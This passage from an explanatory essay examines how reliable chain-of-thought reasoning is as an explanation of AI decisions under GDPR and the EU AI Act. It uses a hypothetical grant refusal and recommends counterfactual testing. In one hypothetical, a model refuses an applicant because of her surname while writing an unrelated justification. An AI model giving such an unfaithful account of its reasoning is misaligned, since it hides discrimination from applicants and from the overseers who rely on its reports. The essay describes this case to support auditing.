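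GPT-4o classified the papers, mostly from excerpts selected for containing words such as "interpretability". It rated each paper on a five-level scale, from no claim about the chain to reliance on the chain for safety. The 21.7 percent are the papers in the top two levels. To validate these ratings, Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80 percent of the papers, and the false-positive rate was 14.3 percent.

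That is weaker support than it sounds. GPT-4o placed ten papers in the top two levels that the human annotator placed lower. If GPT-4o used those levels as often in this sample as it did overall, it put about 22 papers there, and the annotator placed nearly half of them lower. The true share of papers in the top two levels could then be closer to 12 percent, or somewhat higher if GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged there. Agreement "within one level" is also a lenient standard, because a difference of one level can decide whether a paper is in the top two.

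Most of the disagreements involved papers that used the chain inside a method, for example as a reward signal in training. The instructions to GPT-4o listed "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as an example of relying on the chain to reflect the model's computation. But a process reward model can work if it recognises correct steps, whether or not those steps produced the answer. The count therefore includes papers whose methods need only valid chains as well as papers whose methods need faithful ones.

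The medical figure may be more reliable, since the researchers did extra checks, some by hand, on papers in medicine, law and finance, and autonomous systems. It isn't clear whether these checks confirmed the claims about the chain or only the field of each paper. The count covers research papers from April 2024 to June 2025, so it doesn't show how many hospitals use such systems.

### What the law asks

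Suppose Aldery is in the European Union and refuses Mara's application. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions that use their personal data. The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase means on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

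The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

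This right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. A refused grant probably has such effects. A clerk's signature on the letter might not make the decision a human one. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

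When a person uses an AI system's output to make a decision, Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles anyone harmed by that decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the Act lists the system's use as high-risk and no other EU law already provides it.

The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. A grant for heating costs would probably qualify, but one for planting trees probably wouldn't. The grant's purpose isn't in the Aldery file, so it's unclear whether Mara has this right.

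According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public assistance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026. But it depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it is doubtful that Mara could make much use of it before December 2027, whereas the GDPR right already applies.

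### Would a chain of thought be enough?

Mara's chain is short enough to meet the Court's demand for a concise explanation. The chain for a real file might run to thousands of words, with false starts and rechecking. Sending her all of it would come close to the detailed description of every step that the Court rejected.

The words "actually applied" are a bigger obstacle. If the model refused Mara because of her surname but wrote an argument about a possible fee in June, the office would be sending her a principle that it hadn't applied. Her surname is personal data, so she is entitled to learn about its use. The Court wasn't considering language models, and no court is likely to demand a full account of a network's computation. But an office that has only a plausible chain of reasoning can't show that it has met this part of the test.

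The chain also lacks most of what Article 86 requires. It doesn't show whether a clerk read the file, whether the clerk could have overruled the model, or how often clerks overrule it, and only the office can supply those facts.

The Court's suggestion about different data is more promising, because the office only has to change the input and compare the answers. A letter based on such tests might read:

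> We refused your application because we could not confirm that you owed no fees on 30 June. A language model compared your file with the grant rules and proposed the refusal. A member of staff read the file and agreed. When we added proof that no fee fell due in June, the model proposed approval in 49 out of 50 runs. You can send us this proof by 31 July.

Mara can act on this letter. It tells her what the model did and which fact to contest, and it doesn't claim to describe the model's reasoning. To support it, the office would need to keep:

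- the exact file, rules and instructions that the model received
- the model's version and settings, and everything it returned, including the chain if the office can get it
- the sentence of the file or rule behind each reason in the letter
- the results of the repeated runs, including those that didn't support the refusal
- the name of the person who decided, and what they checked or changed

The AI Act will require part of this for high-risk systems. Public bodies and companies that use these systems will have to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. This duty may not cover a reasoning chain that stays with the developer.

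The office can report the effect of a June payment because somebody thought to test it. But if nobody runs the file under another surname, every sentence in the letter could be accurate and the letter could still leave out the reason for the refusal. The office can reduce this risk by testing surnames, streets and places of birth across many files before it starts using the model, so that finding such an effect doesn't depend on Mara suspecting it.
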